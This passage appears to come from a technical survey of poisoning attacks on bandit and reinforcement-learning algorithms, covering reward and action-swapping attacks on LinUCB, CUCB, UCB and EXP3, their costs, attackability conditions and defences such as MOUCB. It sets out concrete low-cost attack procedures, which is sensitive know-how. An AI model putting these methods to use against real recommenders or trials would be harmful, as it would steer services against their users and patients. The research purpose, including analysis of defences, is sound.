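- x_target·θ⊥ = 0
- ‖θ∥ + θ⊥‖ ≤ 1

Here ε is the target's lead over the best other arm, and the last line keeps the poisoned rewards on the same scale as genuine ones. By the theorem, the problem is attackable if and only if the optimum, ε*, is positive. In the example with (0.3, 0.8), ε* is about 1.25, which the attacker reaches by making the other arm's mean appear to be −0.95. For the midpoint target, ε* is 0.

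The true parameter affects the program only through the target's mean reward. If we ignore the length limit, doubling that mean doubles ε*, so the mean affects whether the target is attackable only through its sign. A target with a positive mean is attackable exactly when some parameter gives it a positive reward higher than every other arm's, because the attacker can scale that parameter until the target's reward matches the true one.

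An example from the paper shows why the sign of the target arm's mean reward matters. The target's feature vector is (0, 1), the other arms' are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the true parameter is (1, 1), so the mean rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The other two vectors add up to four times the target's, so under any parameter their average reward is twice the target's. Since the target's mean is 1, at least one of the others must appear to have a mean of 2 or more. If the target's mean were −1, the others would average −2 and the attack would be possible. The attacker could make the target's mean look negative only by lowering its reward in almost every round, at a cost that grows linearly with T. Without the third arm, the attacker could present the parameter (−2, 1), which gives the second arm a mean of 0 and leaves the target's at 1.

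### Why the test works

When ε* is positive, an attacker who knows θ replaces every non-target reward with a noisy reward generated from θ∥ + θ⊥ and leaves the target's rewards unchanged. The learner then faces an ordinary linear bandit in which the target is the best arm by a margin of ε*. The learner's regret guarantee limits non-target pulls to R(T)/ε*, as in the oracle attack on unstructured bandits.

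Unlike in that attack, the attacker sometimes has to raise the rewards of an inferior arm. Suppose the third arm in the example were (−0.2, 0.2) instead of (−1, 2). Its true mean is 0, but under the parameter (−2, 1) its mean would be 0.6. The attacker has to raise the arm's mean reward to 0.6. Otherwise, the rewards would not fit any single parameter, and the learner's guarantee might not apply.

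Conversely, Wang and colleagues prove by contradiction that when ε* is not positive, no attack of sublinear cost can make LinUCB pull the target arm in T − o(T) rounds.

1. Genuine target rewards would dominate the data, so LinUCB's estimate along the target's direction would approach θ∥.
2. The target's allowance for uncertainty would shrink faster than those of the other arms, which LinUCB pulls only o(T) times.
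3. Whenever LinUCB pulled the target, the target's score would be the highest. Since its allowance is smaller, its predicted reward would have to be strictly higher than the others'.
4. LinUCB's own estimate would then supply a θ⊥ with a positive ε, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument is convincing when ε* is clearly negative because of the arms' geometry, but it has a gap when ε* is exactly 0. With the earlier arms (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2) and a true parameter of (1, 0), the target's mean and ε* are both 0. An attacker who knows T could lower every target reward by δ = T^(−0.1) and make the other arms' rewards average −2δ, which puts the target ahead by δ. The changes to the target's rewards total T^0.9. LinUCB's regret is of order √T, so it pulls the other arms at most about √T/δ = T^0.6 times. Both quantities grow more slowly than T, so the attack succeeds even though the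 theorem rules it out. The proof assumes that the effect of tampering on the target's estimate fades faster than the other arms' allowances, which isn't true here.

The length limit is another weak point. The proof keeps LinUCB's estimate within the limit by setting a high enough penalty on large weights, but the right penalty depends on data that the learner doesn't have at the start.

### Attacking without knowing the parameter

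An attacker who doesn't know θ needs only the target arm's mean reward for the program. But a learner rarely pulls an inferior target, so the attacker sees few of that arm's rewards. Wang and colleagues solve this problem with a two-stage attack.

1. The attacker picks an invented parameter under which the target leads by the widest possible margin. If no parameter puts the target ahead, as with the midpoint, the attacker gives up.
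2. For the first T₁ rounds, it replaces all rewards, including the target's, with rewards generated from the invented parameter. The learner soon pulls the target in most rounds, and the attacker averages the clean rewards it intercepts.
3. It solves the program using this average, and gives up if the optimum is not positive.
4. For the remaining rounds, it generates the non-target rewards from the solution and passes on the target's genuine rewards, with one exception. The first target reward after round T₁ includes a correction for all the invented ones before it.

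The correction works because LinUCB stores only the sum of an arm's rewards. If the invented mean was 0.5 too high over 100 pulls, this one reward has to be about 50 lower than normal.

A longer first stage raises the attack cost and leaves more misleading records of the non-target arms, but a shorter one gives a worse estimate of the target's mean, so the target's genuine rewards are slightly inconsistent with the presented parameter for the rest of play. Against LinUCB, the best compromise is T₁ = √T. The cost and the number of non-target pulls are then at most of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors and a factor of d/ε*, where d is the number of features.

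The same attack also works on Robust Phase Elimination, a learner that Bogunovic and colleagues designed to tolerate total corruption below the order of √T. Its regret can grow with the square of the corruption, so the attacker shortens the first stage to T^(2/5) rounds. This raises the total corruption the attack uses from the order of T^(3/4) to the order of T^(4/5), far above what the learner was designed to tolerate. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and T^(4/5) is about 63,000. The robust learner therefore makes the attack use more corruption but does not prevent it. Both figures are upper bounds for this attack, and the least corruption that would suffice is an open question.

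The attacker has to know the horizon to choose T₁. Wang and colleagues suggest restarting the attack with ever longer horizons, but leave the proof to future work. They also concede that a learner with a change detector could notice the switch between stages.

### Simulations with random arms

The simulations used 30 arms with ten features each, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, with results averaged over ten runs. Both the attack with known θ and the two-stage attack made LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination pull the target in most rounds at a sublinear cost. The two-stage attack cost more, mainly because it changed the rewards by a nearly constant amount in every round of the first stage.

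Wang and colleagues redrew each problem until it was attackable, so their results don't show how common attackable problems are, but the set-up allows an estimate. Because all feature vectors had length 1, no other arm's vector points as closely in the target's direction as the target's own, so a target with a positive mean beats every other arm under the parameter θ∥. A target with a negative mean is attackable only if some θ⊥ lowers all 29 other arms at once, which is possible for fewer than 2% of random sets of this size. About half of random targets were therefore attackable, nearly all because their mean was positive.

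A separate simulation measured how often the attacker wrongly gives up on an attackable problem. It used a problem with a reported ε* of only 0.005, and the errors almost disappeared once the first stage lasted more than 50 rounds. However, the printed arms, (0, 1), (0.11, 1.1) and (−2, 0), with (0, 0.5) as the true parameter, give an ε* of about −0.02, which makes the problem not attackable. With (−1, 0) as the third arm, ε* is 0.0045, which suggests a misprint. Even with this correction, the test is easier than the small ε* implies, because the attacker reaches the right answer with any estimate of the target's mean between 0 and about 0.74, and the true mean is 0.5.

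### Choosing sets of arms

Arms can also be correlated because they share components. In a combinatorial bandit, the learner chooses a set of base arms, called a super arm, and sees the outcome of each base arm that its choice triggers. When a delivery company chooses a route, for example, each road is a base arm and the route is a super arm, so delays on a road affect every route that uses it.

The number of super arms can grow exponentially with the number of base arms, m. An attack that treated each super arm as a separate arm could have a cost sublinear in T but far larger than any realistic horizon. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires an attack to work at every horizon above a threshold that grows only polynomially with m and 1/p*, where p* is the smallest non-zero probability that a super arm triggers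 one of its base arms. The paper measures cost by the number of altered outcomes.

Their attack sets the outcome of every base arm outside the target super arm to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Whether this is enough depends on the gap

Δ = (target's true reward) − (highest reward of any other super arm when all base arms outside the target pay 0)

If Δ is positive, the problem is attackable, and an attack on CUCB (the combinatorial version of UCB) can succeed at a cost logarithmic in T. If Δ is negative, no attack of sufficiently low cost succeeds against CUCB. The theorem does not cover Δ = 0, because the outcome then depends on how the learner breaks ties.

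A competitor that shares base arms with the target keeps the genuine value of those arms, because the attacker can't lower it without changing the rewards the learner receives when it pulls the target. The importance of this limit depends on the problem. If the learner minimises costs between 0 and 1, the attacker sets the costs of base arms outside the target to 1 instead of setting their rewards to 0.

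| Problem | What the learner chooses | Gap Δ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree | The cheapest set of links that connects a network | Never negative | All trees have the same number of links, so a competitor must swap some of the target's for links that cost 1 |
| Cascading bandit | A list of items, of which a user clicks the first attractive one | Never negative, counting all orders of the list as targets | Items outside the list appear never to get clicks |
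| Maximum coverage | A fixed number of people who pass on a message | Never negative | People outside the target set appear to reach nobody |
| Shortest path | A route between two points | Either sign | Routes can have different numbers of links |

Balasubramanian and colleagues give a shortest-path example from the social network of the photo site Flickr. The best path completes its final stretch in two links, while the target path needs three links with a total cost above 2. Each link can cost at most 1, so the attacker can't make the two-link stretch appear to cost more than the target's three links. An attacker who could report larger costs would not have this problem. But larger changes to the rewards don't help with the midpoint target in the linear bandit.

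The experiments used part of the Flickr network, with 1,892 nodes and 7,052 links, and 5,000 films from MovieLens for the cascading bandit. The attack succeeded at sublinear cost on spanning trees, film lists, coverage and randomly chosen target paths. On 100 target paths built to have a negative gap, the cost grew linearly and the learner almost never chose the target.

The attack also failed on influence maximisation, a harder version of coverage in which messages spread over several steps. The learner there chooses sets by an approximate method, so it isn't a no-regret learner and the theorem doesn't apply. The failure therefore doesn't prove that the problem is safe.

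### When the attacker has to know the problem

An attacker who doesn't know the parameter of an attackable linear bandit can learn what it needs while attacking LinUCB, at a reasonable cost. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a combinatorial problem in which the attacker can't do this. The problem has n pairs of base arms, a_j and b_j. In the version below, the paper's parameter ε equals 0.05.

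| Super arm | Reward | What the learner observes |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary pair | 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85 | Its a_j and b_j |
| One special pair | 1.00 + 0.95 = 1.95 | Its a_j and b_j |
| Safe option | 1.90, always | Nothing |
| All b's together | 0.95·n + 0.95 | Every b_j |

The attacker would accept any pair, but only the special pair beats the safe option. An attacker who knows which pair is special can succeed by setting all other outcomes to 0. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to make the learner try the pairs, because no other super arm reveals the a's.

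CUCB tries the first pair only when all the other b's look almost worthless, because otherwise it prefers to pull all the b's together. To make CUCB try the second pair, the attacker must first make b₂ look good again. Until CUCB pulls that pair, it observes b₂ only when it pulls all the b's together, and it must do so often enough for good outcomes to outweigh the earlier bad ones. In those rounds the attacker must keep the remaining b's looking worthless, which adds to the bad outcomes the attacker must later outweigh for the third pair.

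With these numbers, each new pair takes at least five times as many such pulls as the one before. (The printed proof gives ten times because it omits a factor of 3.) Reaching the tenth pair takes more than 3 million pulls, and reaching the twentieth takes more than 10 trillion. If there are 40 pairs, an attacker who has reached the twentieth has only an even chance of having found the special one.

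For a fixed number of pairs, the search is probably finite, so the problem might still count as attackable under the definition for plain bandits. The construction is also artificial. In spanning trees, film lists and coverage, the gap is never negative, so an attacker can pick a target without knowing the means. An attacker who does this for shortest paths may pick a target with a negative gap.

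### Decisions in several steps

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the convex program to linear Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, an action affects the next state as well as the current reward. The process is linear if the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features of the state and action. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each, and the attacker wants it to follow a target policy, which prescribes an action for each state.

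With one step and one state, their program is the same as the one for linear bandits, except for a looser length limit. With one step and several states, a single parameter has to fit the target action's genuine rewards in every state the learner visits. Suppose the true parameter is again (0.3, 0.8) and both states offer the actions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attacker wants the learner to choose (1, 0) in the first state and (0, 1) in the second. The attacker can achieve either goal alone, but the attack fails when it pursues both, because the genuine rewards then fix both coordinates of the parameter and make (0, 1) look better in both states.

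With more steps, the program compares each action's value, which is its immediate reward plus the expected later rewards. The attacker can also lower rewards in states the target policy never reaches. States the policy does reach can protect the learner, even when every state and action has its own independent reward.

For example, suppose the target action gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to a state worth 1 with probability 10%, and otherwise to a state worth 0. Its total value is 0.3. Another action always leads to the good state. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can lower the second action's immediate reward no further than 0, which leaves it with a value of 1. The attacker could also lower the reward in the good state, but would then have to alter a tenth of all episodes even after the learner had adopted the target policy. Balasubramanian and colleagues had already covered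 problems with known transition probabilities by treating each state-action pair as a base arm and each policy as a super arm.

The theorem again uses the sign of the optimum to determine safety, but its proof establishes safety at an optimum of 0 only against attacks that the program can express. The program cannot express the one-step example with δ = T^(−0.1), because that attack changes the target's own rewards.

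For an attacker who doesn't know the process, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage attack with a cost of order T^(3/4). The guarantee assumes the first stage succeeds and the learner belongs to a particular class of optimistic algorithms. The bound also includes a factor of d^(3/2)·H^(5/2), which is 10,000 for ten features (d) and ten steps (H). In that case, ignoring constants, the bound exceeds the largest possible cost, 10T, until T passes a trillion.

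The researchers tested the program on three simulated control tasks. Because these tasks aren't linear, a neural network first learned features that made them approximately linear. One target policy made Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, run backwards. For each task, the researchers collected 100 learned versions that the program classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust, and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes. They judged the attacks by whether the cost levelled off and whether the learner adopted the target policy.

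| Task | Classed as attackable: attack succeeded (cost / policy) | Classed as robust: attack failed (cost / policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% / 100% | 94% / 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% / 98% | 92% / 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% / 97% | 95% / 93% |

The program predicted the results well, although between 5% and 12% of the attacks on versions predicted to be robust succeeded by one measure or the other. The same task appears in both columns because the network learned different features in different training runs, so whether a low-cost attack was possible depended on the learned features as well as on the task. The paper states in its conclusion that the program predicts attack success in the original environments, but it cautions earlier that there may be no guarantee for them.

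## Attacks that change which arm is played

An attacker can also poison a bandit learner by making the environment play a different arm from the one the learner chose, without altering any reward. Liu and Lai measure how much the attacker interferes by counting the rounds in which it swaps the arm.

Suppose arms A, B and C have means of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with σ = 0.1, and the attacker wants UCB to pull B. The attacker does not interfere with UCB's three opening pulls. If their rewards equal the means, round 4 goes as follows:

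1. UCB chooses A, whose index is 1.25, against 0.85 for B and 0.45 for C.
2. The attacker passes C to the environment instead of A.
3. The environment returns a reward from C, say 0.08.
4. UCB records 0.08 for A, so A's average falls from 0.90 to 0.49.

In round 5, A's index is 0.76 and B's is 0.88. UCB chooses B, and the attacker lets the choice through.

### Finding the worst arm

An attacker who knows which arm is worst can substitute it whenever the learner chooses a non-target arm. Liu and Lai call this the oracle attack. To the learner, arms A, B and C then appear to have means of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Let D be the true mean of the target, B, minus that of the worst arm, here 0.4. As in the oracle attack on rewards, a learner with regret R(T) chooses non-target arms at most R(T)/D times, so the attack works on any no-regret learner.

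An attacker who doesn't know the means has to find the worst arm during play. It knows which arm really produced each reward, so it can keep a correct average for every arm while the learner's averages are wrong. In Liu and Lai's LCB attack (for lower confidence bound), the attacker responds to each non-target choice by substituting the arm with the lowest value of

(attacker's average for arm i) − β(number of times the environment played arm i)

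Here β is the same confidence width as in ACE. Subtracting it makes the attacker try arms it has rarely observed, since one of them could be worse than it looks. In the example, with δ = 0.05, the lower bounds after the opening pulls are 0.57 for A, 0.17 for B and −0.23 for C. The attacker substitutes C immediately, and it never substitutes another arm if later rewards stay close to the means.

If we ignore noise, UCB pulls A ten times in 100,000 rounds, and the attacker swaps all but the first of these pulls, making nine swaps in total. UCB also pulls C seven times, but the attacker doesn't need to swap those pulls. UCB pulls B the other 99,983 times, compared with about seven times without an attack.

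Liu and Lai prove that the LCB attack works on UCB in three steps.

1. With high probability, all the attacker's averages stay within their confidence widths.
2. The attacker can then mistake arm j for the worst arm only while it has few observations of j. If D_j is arm j's lead over the worst arm, the mistakes stop after at most 8σ²·log(π²KT²/3δ)/D_j² plays of j. In the example, this is about 14 plays of B or 4 of A, and UCB's own pulls soon supply the 14 plays of B.
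3. The learner's average for every non-target arm therefore approaches the worst arm's mean. UCB returns to such an arm only while the arm's allowance for uncertainty can make up for the target's lead.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of swaps is at most

(K − 1)/(4D²) · ( a + √(a² + 4D·s) )²

where

a = 3σ·√(log T) + σ·√(2K·log(π²T²/3δ))

s = Σ_{j ≠ worst} (8σ²/D_j)·log(π²KT²/3δ)

UCB pulls the target in all remaining rounds. The term a combines UCB's allowance with the noise in its averages, and s covers the reward that non-target arms gain from the attacker's mistakes. Both a² and s grow like log T, so the number of swaps does too. If no arm is closer to the worst arm than the target is, the bound is of order K²σ²·log T/D².

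For the three arms, the theorem's bound is 138 swaps in 100,000 rounds, compared with the nine estimated above. The bound is higher partly because the proof counts all the attacker's mistakes once for each non-target arm, although the arms share them. It also becomes very large if some arm's mean is almost equal to the worst arm's, even though confusing those two arms would hardly matter.

### Why the target cannot be the worst arm

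If the target is C, replacing the rewards from A and B with rewards from C only makes all three arms look equally bad. Any average of genuine rewards tends to at least 0.1, which is C's mean, so the attacker cannot push A or B below C. UCB then divides its pulls among the arms, because the arm it has pulled least has the largest allowance for uncertainty.

To put C ahead, the attacker must also raise C's average by sometimes substituting A when the learner chooses C. Keeping a fixed lead requires swapping in a fixed share of C's pulls. Each swap adds 0.8 to C's total on average, so a lead of 0.1 requires a swap in one of every eight pulls. Liu and Lai prove that no attack with a logarithmic number of swaps can make UCB pull the worst arm in all but a logarithmic number of rounds, even if the attacker knows the means.

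They go further and conclude that no effective attack exists in this case, but their analysis allows one that uses more swaps. The attacker can let C's lead shrink as T grows. With n swaps in C's favour, the lead after T rounds is 0.8·n/T, and UCB pulls A and B about 9σ²·log T/lead² times each. The total number of swaps is lowest when n is of order T^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3), the same rate as for fake records that promote a target at the bottom of the reward range. (Liu and Lai's formula gives this rate, although their text has (log T)^(2/3).) In the example, the attacker would need about 6,000 swaps in 100,000 rounds. This is hundreds of times as many as promoting B takes, but the number still grows more slowly than T.

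### Genuine rewards compared with altered rewards

When the attacker swaps arms, the learner receives only rewards that the environment could produce. On a site that records clicks, each poisoned reward is 0 or 1, so a range check would not detect the attack.

However, the attacker no longer controls the size of the change. It can't widen the target's lead beyond D, so UCB keeps pulling the other arms, and the number of rounds the attacker has to change grows with log T. That number also depends heavily on D. If B's mean were 0.15 instead of 0.5, its lead over C would be 0.05, and UCB would pull each of the other arms about 400 times in 100,000 rounds.

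The gap between the best arm's mean reward and the target's hardly matters, because each swap counts as 1 whatever the difference in reward. Raising A's mean from 0.9 to 2 would add only a few swaps, to make up for A's unaltered first reward. With an attack that lowers rewards, the same increase would require a larger reduction on every altered pull.

Swapping arms also directly harms the people the system serves. If an attacker lowers a reward, the visitor still sees the article that the learner chose. After a swap, the visitor sees the worst article, and in a clinical trial a patient would receive the worst treatment. Swaps leave evidence that reward poisoning doesn't, because a platform could compare the learner's choices with a separate record of what people received.

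### Simulated attacks on UCB

Liu and Lai simulated the LCB attack with ten arms over 10 million rounds and averaged the results over 20 trials. The arms' mean rewards ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and the target arm's mean was the second lowest, at 0.2. The attack made UCB pull the target arm in nearly every round.

Liu and Lai plot the number of swaps, which can be roughly checked using UCB's rule. For σ = 0.1, UCB should pull each non-target arm about 145 times, which requires about 1,200 swaps. The theorem allows about 27,000. For σ = 0.5, the same calculation gives about 29,000 swaps, only 0.3% of the rounds, which is consistent with a plot whose scale runs to 30,000. When Liu and Lai increased σ and the target's lead together, the scale ran only to 1,500, as expected if the number of swaps depends mainly on the ratio of the two.

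### Swapping arms in linear contextual bandits

With contexts, the worst arm can differ from one visitor to the next. If the attacker always substituted the current visitor's worst arm, the rewards credited to a non-target arm might not fit any single weight vector, and a linear learner's regret guarantee might not apply. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, solve this by choosing the substitute at random. When the learner chooses a non-target arm, the attacker substitutes the target with probability ε and the visitor's worst arm otherwise, where

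ε = [ (1 − α)·x·θ_target − worst ] / [ x·θ_target − worst ]

Here "worst" is the lowest expected reward for visitor x, and α is a parameter below 1/2. The substitution makes the expected reward exactly 1 − α times the target's. For example, if α = 0.2 and a visitor's expected reward is 0.5 from the target and 0.1 from the worst arm, the attacker substitutes the target 75% of the time and the worst arm 25% of the time, for an average of 0.4. Every non-target arm then appears to have the weights (1 − α)·θ_target, so the target looks best to the learner for every visitor.

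The method assumes that all expected rewards are positive and that, for every visitor, the worst arm's expected reward is at most 1 − 2α times the target's, so the target can't be the worst arm for anyone. *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2023) shows that without this condition, some sequences of contexts allow no efficient attack on LinUCB.

In the white-box version, the attacker knows all the weight vectors and can make any no-regret learner pull the target arm in T − o(T) rounds with o(T) swaps. Against LinUCB, the attacker needs at most on the order of (log T)² swaps. Garcelon and colleagues' reward attack on LinUCB has a bound of the same order, although they measure the attacker's effort differently.

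In the black-box version, the attacker must estimate the weights and needs to know only α or a lower bound on it. It again finds the worst arm with lower confidence bounds. Because the attacker chooses the substitute at random, it can use each swapped round to update its estimates for both the worst arm and the target. For example, if it plays the worst arm with probability 25%, it estimates that arm's reward by recording four times the reward when it plays the arm and 0 when it plays the target, which gives the right value on average. The bound for LinUCB rises to the order of (log T)³, so the abstract's "logarithm cost" understates the bound for both versions.

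Liu and Lai tested both versions for a million rounds with ten arms and six features. The table shows how often each learner pulled the target arm.

| Learner | Data | No attack | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Synthetic | 0.2% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy | Jester | 0.6% | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| Epsilon-greedy | MovieLens | 0.3% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| LinUCB | Synthetic | 0.9% | 98.1% | 91.6% |
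| LinUCB | Jester | 1.7% | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| LinUCB | MovieLens | 1.3% | 96.9% | 88.7% |
| LinTS | Synthetic | 0.5% | 98.1% | 91.8% |
| LinTS | Jester | 1.8% | 90.8% | 86.3% |
| LinTS | MovieLens | 1.0% | 95.7% | 82.5% |

Liu and Lai had suggested in their earlier paper that the randomness of Bayesian learners might make them more resistant to attack. LinTS, a Bayesian learner, was only slightly harder to steer than LinUCB. Still, during the black-box attack on MovieLens, LinTS pulled other arms in 175,000 rounds, and the attacker had to intervene in most of them. Liu and Lai report that the number of swaps grew more slowly than T in every case.

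The theorems do not explain these results. In a million-round run on the synthetic data, the white-box bound for LinUCB exceeds 4 million swaps, even for a target with an expected reward of 1 for every visitor. The black-box bound exceeds 4 trillion. Both bounds are informative only for much longer runs.

### A learner that allows for swaps

Liu and Lai also propose a defence, maximum offset UCB (MOUCB), for a learner that knows an upper limit A on the number of swaps. After N pulls of an arm, A swaps can shift the arm's average by at most A/N times the difference between the best and worst means. MOUCB adds this possible shift to the arm's index, so an arm that looks bad only because of swaps still gets enough pulls for its average to recover.

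The learner doesn't know the spread, so it first pulls every arm 2A times. With at most A swaps in total, the attacker can then hide no more than half of the spread between the best and worst arms. Twice the observed spread, with an allowance for noise, is therefore a safe upper limit. After the opening pulls, MOUCB chooses the arm with the highest value of

m_a + b(N_a) + (2A/N_a)·W

where m_a is the arm's average, b(N) = σ·√(2K·log(π²N²/3δ)/N) is a confidence width, and W is the largest value of m_i − m_j + b(N_i) + b(N_j) over all pairs of arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order max(log T, A) for a fixed set of arms. A learner that sets A to the order of log T keeps logarithmic regret under any attack within that limit, including the number of swaps that defeats ordinary UCB.

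In the simulation, Liu and Lai capped the attacker at 2,000 swaps and set A to 3,000, again with ten arms and 10 million rounds. MOUCB pulled the best arm almost as often under the LCB and oracle attacks as UCB did without an attack. The loss from the defence is hard to see on a plot of 10 million pulls, but the opening takes 60,000 rounds and loses about 27,000 in expected reward. If σ was again 0.1, UCB would lose only about 40 in the whole run without an attack. Under attack, it would lose about 4 million, so the defence is worthwhile if an attack is reasonably likely. The guarantee fails if the attacker makes more than A swaps, but a larger A makes the opening longer.

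MOUCB does not use contexts. For contextual learners, Liu and Lai tested existing robust algorithms on the synthetic data. Both versions of the attack defeated RobustBandit with a sublinear number of swaps. Liu and Lai attribute this to RobustBandit's regret bound, which grows as the number of swaps times √T. At a million rounds, 1,000 swaps are enough to make that bound useless. Both versions also defeated CW-OFUL, a learner designed for corrupted linear bandits, when it wasn't given a limit on the number of swaps. When it was given the limit and the attacker had to stop after 3,000 swaps, its regret stayed sublinear.

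## Attacks on EXP3 and other algorithms built for adversarial rewards

Unlike UCB and Thompson sampling, EXP3 does not assume that each arm's rewards vary around a fixed mean. Its regret guarantee holds even if an opponent chose every reward before play started. An attacker who sees the learner's choices can still steer EXP3 by poisoning its rewards. Over T rounds, the total change to the rewards is of order √T, compared with log T for UCB.

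### How EXP3 chooses an arm

Papers on this setting use losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so a click might be a loss of 0 and a non-click a loss of 1. Before the first round, an opponent chooses every arm's loss for every round, in any pattern. Regret is the learner's expected total loss minus the lowest total loss of any single arm.

A deterministic learner can't guarantee low regret when rewards are adversarial. An opponent who knows the learner's rule can predict each pull and give that arm a loss of 1 and the others a loss of 0. With two arms, the learner loses T over T rounds, while one of the arms has a total loss of at most T/2, so the learner's regret is at least T/2.

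EXP3 therefore draws its arms at random. It starts by giving every arm a weight of 1, and each round has three steps.

1. EXP3 sets each arm's probability π_a to the arm's weight divided by the sum of all weights.
2. It draws an arm from these probabilities and sees that arm's loss ℓ.
3. It multiplies the arm's weight by exp(−η·ℓ/π_a) and leaves the other weights unchanged.

The learning rate η controls how fast the weights change. Dividing the loss by the probability corrects for EXP3 pulling some arms more often than others. If it pulls arm A with probability 5% and A's loss is 0.5, it records a loss of 10 when it pulls A and 0 when it doesn't, which averages 0.5 per round.

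The regret is at most log K/η + ηTK/2. This bound is smallest when η = √(2·log K/(TK)), where it equals √(2TK·log K). For two arms and a million rounds, η is about 0.0008 and the regret is at most 1,665.

### Why the guarantee does not protect EXP3

EXP3's regret guarantee applies to the observed rewards. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) points out that this regret is measured against the arm with the best observed rewards, which may not be the best arm on clean rewards.

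This distinction matters little against a blind attacker, who must change the arms' losses before the learner pulls an arm. If C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any arm's loss, then EXP3's regret on the clean losses is at most its usual bound plus 2C. The attacker can therefore cause linear regret only if C grows in proportion to T.

An attacker who sees which arm EXP3 pulls needs far less corruption, because it changes a loss only when EXP3 pulls a non-target arm. As with the oracle attack, EXP3's regret guarantee keeps those pulls rare.

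Even a regret guarantee on the clean losses would not always prevent the learner from pulling the target arm. Ma and Zhou give an example in which one arm has a loss of 1 − 1/√T in every round and the other has a loss of 1. A learner that always pulls the second arm has a regret of only √T. With a million rounds, the losses are 0.999 and 1, and the regret is 1,000, which is within EXP3's bound of 1,665.

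This can't happen in a stochastic problem with a fixed gap, because always pulling the inferior arm causes linear regret. In Ma and Zhou's example, the gap shrinks as T grows, so choosing the wrong arm adds little to the learner's regret but harms the competitor. If two products are equally popular, a shop that always recommends the first has no regret, but the seller of the second gets no recommendations.

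### Template attacks

Ma and Zhou call their method a template attack because, before play starts, the attacker fixes a rule for which losses to show the learner. As in the oracle attack, the learner's regret guarantee then applies to the changed problem. EXP3's guarantee also covers losses that change over time, so drift does not weaken the proof here as it did for ACE.

The attack is easy when the target arm's loss is always at least ρ below 1, because the attacker only has to set every other arm's loss to 1. For a learner with regret of order T^α, the attack cost is of order T^α/ρ, as given earlier. Suppose arm A always has a loss of 0 and the target always has a loss of 0.5. Once the attacker raises A's loss to 1, each pull of A adds 0.5 to the regret, so EXP3's regret bound of 1,665 over a million rounds allows at most about 3,330 pulls of A.

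Clicks don't meet this condition, since every non-click is a loss of 1. But if clicks are random and independent, the same argument works on average, with the target's click rate in place of ρ. If the target has a click rate of 20% and a single competitor, the learner would pick the competitor in at most about 8,300 of a million rounds.

**The general case.** The target's loss may also be 1 in every round, like that of an article nobody clicks. Raising the other arms' losses to 1 would then only produce a tie, so the attacker must lower the target's loss as well. In round t, it shows a target loss of

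min(1 − t^(α+ε−1), clean loss)

where ε is a parameter between 0 and 1 − α. For EXP3, α is 1/2. With ε = 1/4, the target's loss can be at most 0.5 in round 16, 0.9 in round 10,000 and 0.968 in round one million.

A larger ε gives the target a wider lead, so the learner pulls non-target arms less often, at most on the order of T^(1−ε) times. But the attacker must create this lead in nearly every round, which takes a total change of order T^(α+ε). The two orders are equal when ε = (1 − α)/2, and the total change is then of order T^((1+α)/2).

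For EXP3, the bound over T rounds is of order T^(1/2) in the easy case and T^(3/4) in the general case. At a million rounds, these are 1,000 and about 31,600 before constants. With the constants for two arms, the general bound is about 95,000.

The attacker needs to know α, or an upper limit on it, but neither the learner's algorithm nor the horizon. It also doesn't need to know which case it faces. If the target's loss comes within ρ of 1 in only τ rounds, the general attack on EXP3 with ε = 1/4 has a total cost of at most

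1/ρ⁴ + τ + M·√T/ρ

where M is the constant in EXP3's regret bound. When τ is 0, this exceeds the easy-case bound by only 1/ρ⁴, which doesn't grow with T.

### The least an attack on EXP3 can cost

EXP3's learning rate η limits how much an attacker can lower an arm's probability by changing one loss. When EXP3 pulls arm a, which it does with probability π_a, and sees a loss of ℓ, it multiplies the arm's weight by exp(−η·ℓ/π_a), which is at least 1 − η·ℓ/π_a. The arm's probability therefore falls by at most η·ℓ, and losses on other arms can only raise it.

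Ma and Zhou apply this to the problem in which A's loss is 0 and the target's is 0.5, so all the loss that EXP3 observes on A comes from the attacker. With two arms, A starts with a probability of 1/2, and a successful attack must bring it close to 0. The attacker must therefore change the losses by a total of at least about 1/(2η). With the best learning rate for a million rounds, this is about 600, compared with the upper bound of 3,330.

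The theorem is stated for attackers who don't know the learner's algorithm, so their attack has to work on every learner with regret of order T^α. These learners include EXP3 with a learning rate of order T^(−α), and an attack on it must make a total change to the rewards of at least order T^α. The proof doesn't use the attacker's ignorance, so the same minimum applies to an attacker who knows that the learner is EXP3. The theorem doesn't imply that every learner is this hard to attack.

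The calculation also holds for losses above 1. The attack on UCB that needs the smallest total change to the rewards makes one very large change at the start, but against EXP3 a single change would have to be at least as large as the sum of the many small changes that would otherwise be needed.

The lower and upper bounds match up to constants in the easy case, although the paper's abstract describes them as matching in general. In the general case, the lower bound is 1,000 and the upper bound is 31,600 for EXP3 at a million rounds, and closing this gap is an open problem.

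### Experiments on EXP3

Ma and Zhou tested the easy and hard cases with two arms each and averaged the results over ten trials. The non-target arm's loss was always 0. In the easy case, the target's loss was always 0.5, and they used the simpler attack. In the hard case, the target's loss was always 1, and they used the general attack with ε = 1/4.

| Rounds | Easy problem: target pulled | Easy problem: total change | Hard problem: total change |
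|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 185 | 420 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 872 | 2,840 |
| 100,000 | 96.3% | 3,670 | 18,500 |
| 1 million | 98.5% | 14,500 | 114,000 |

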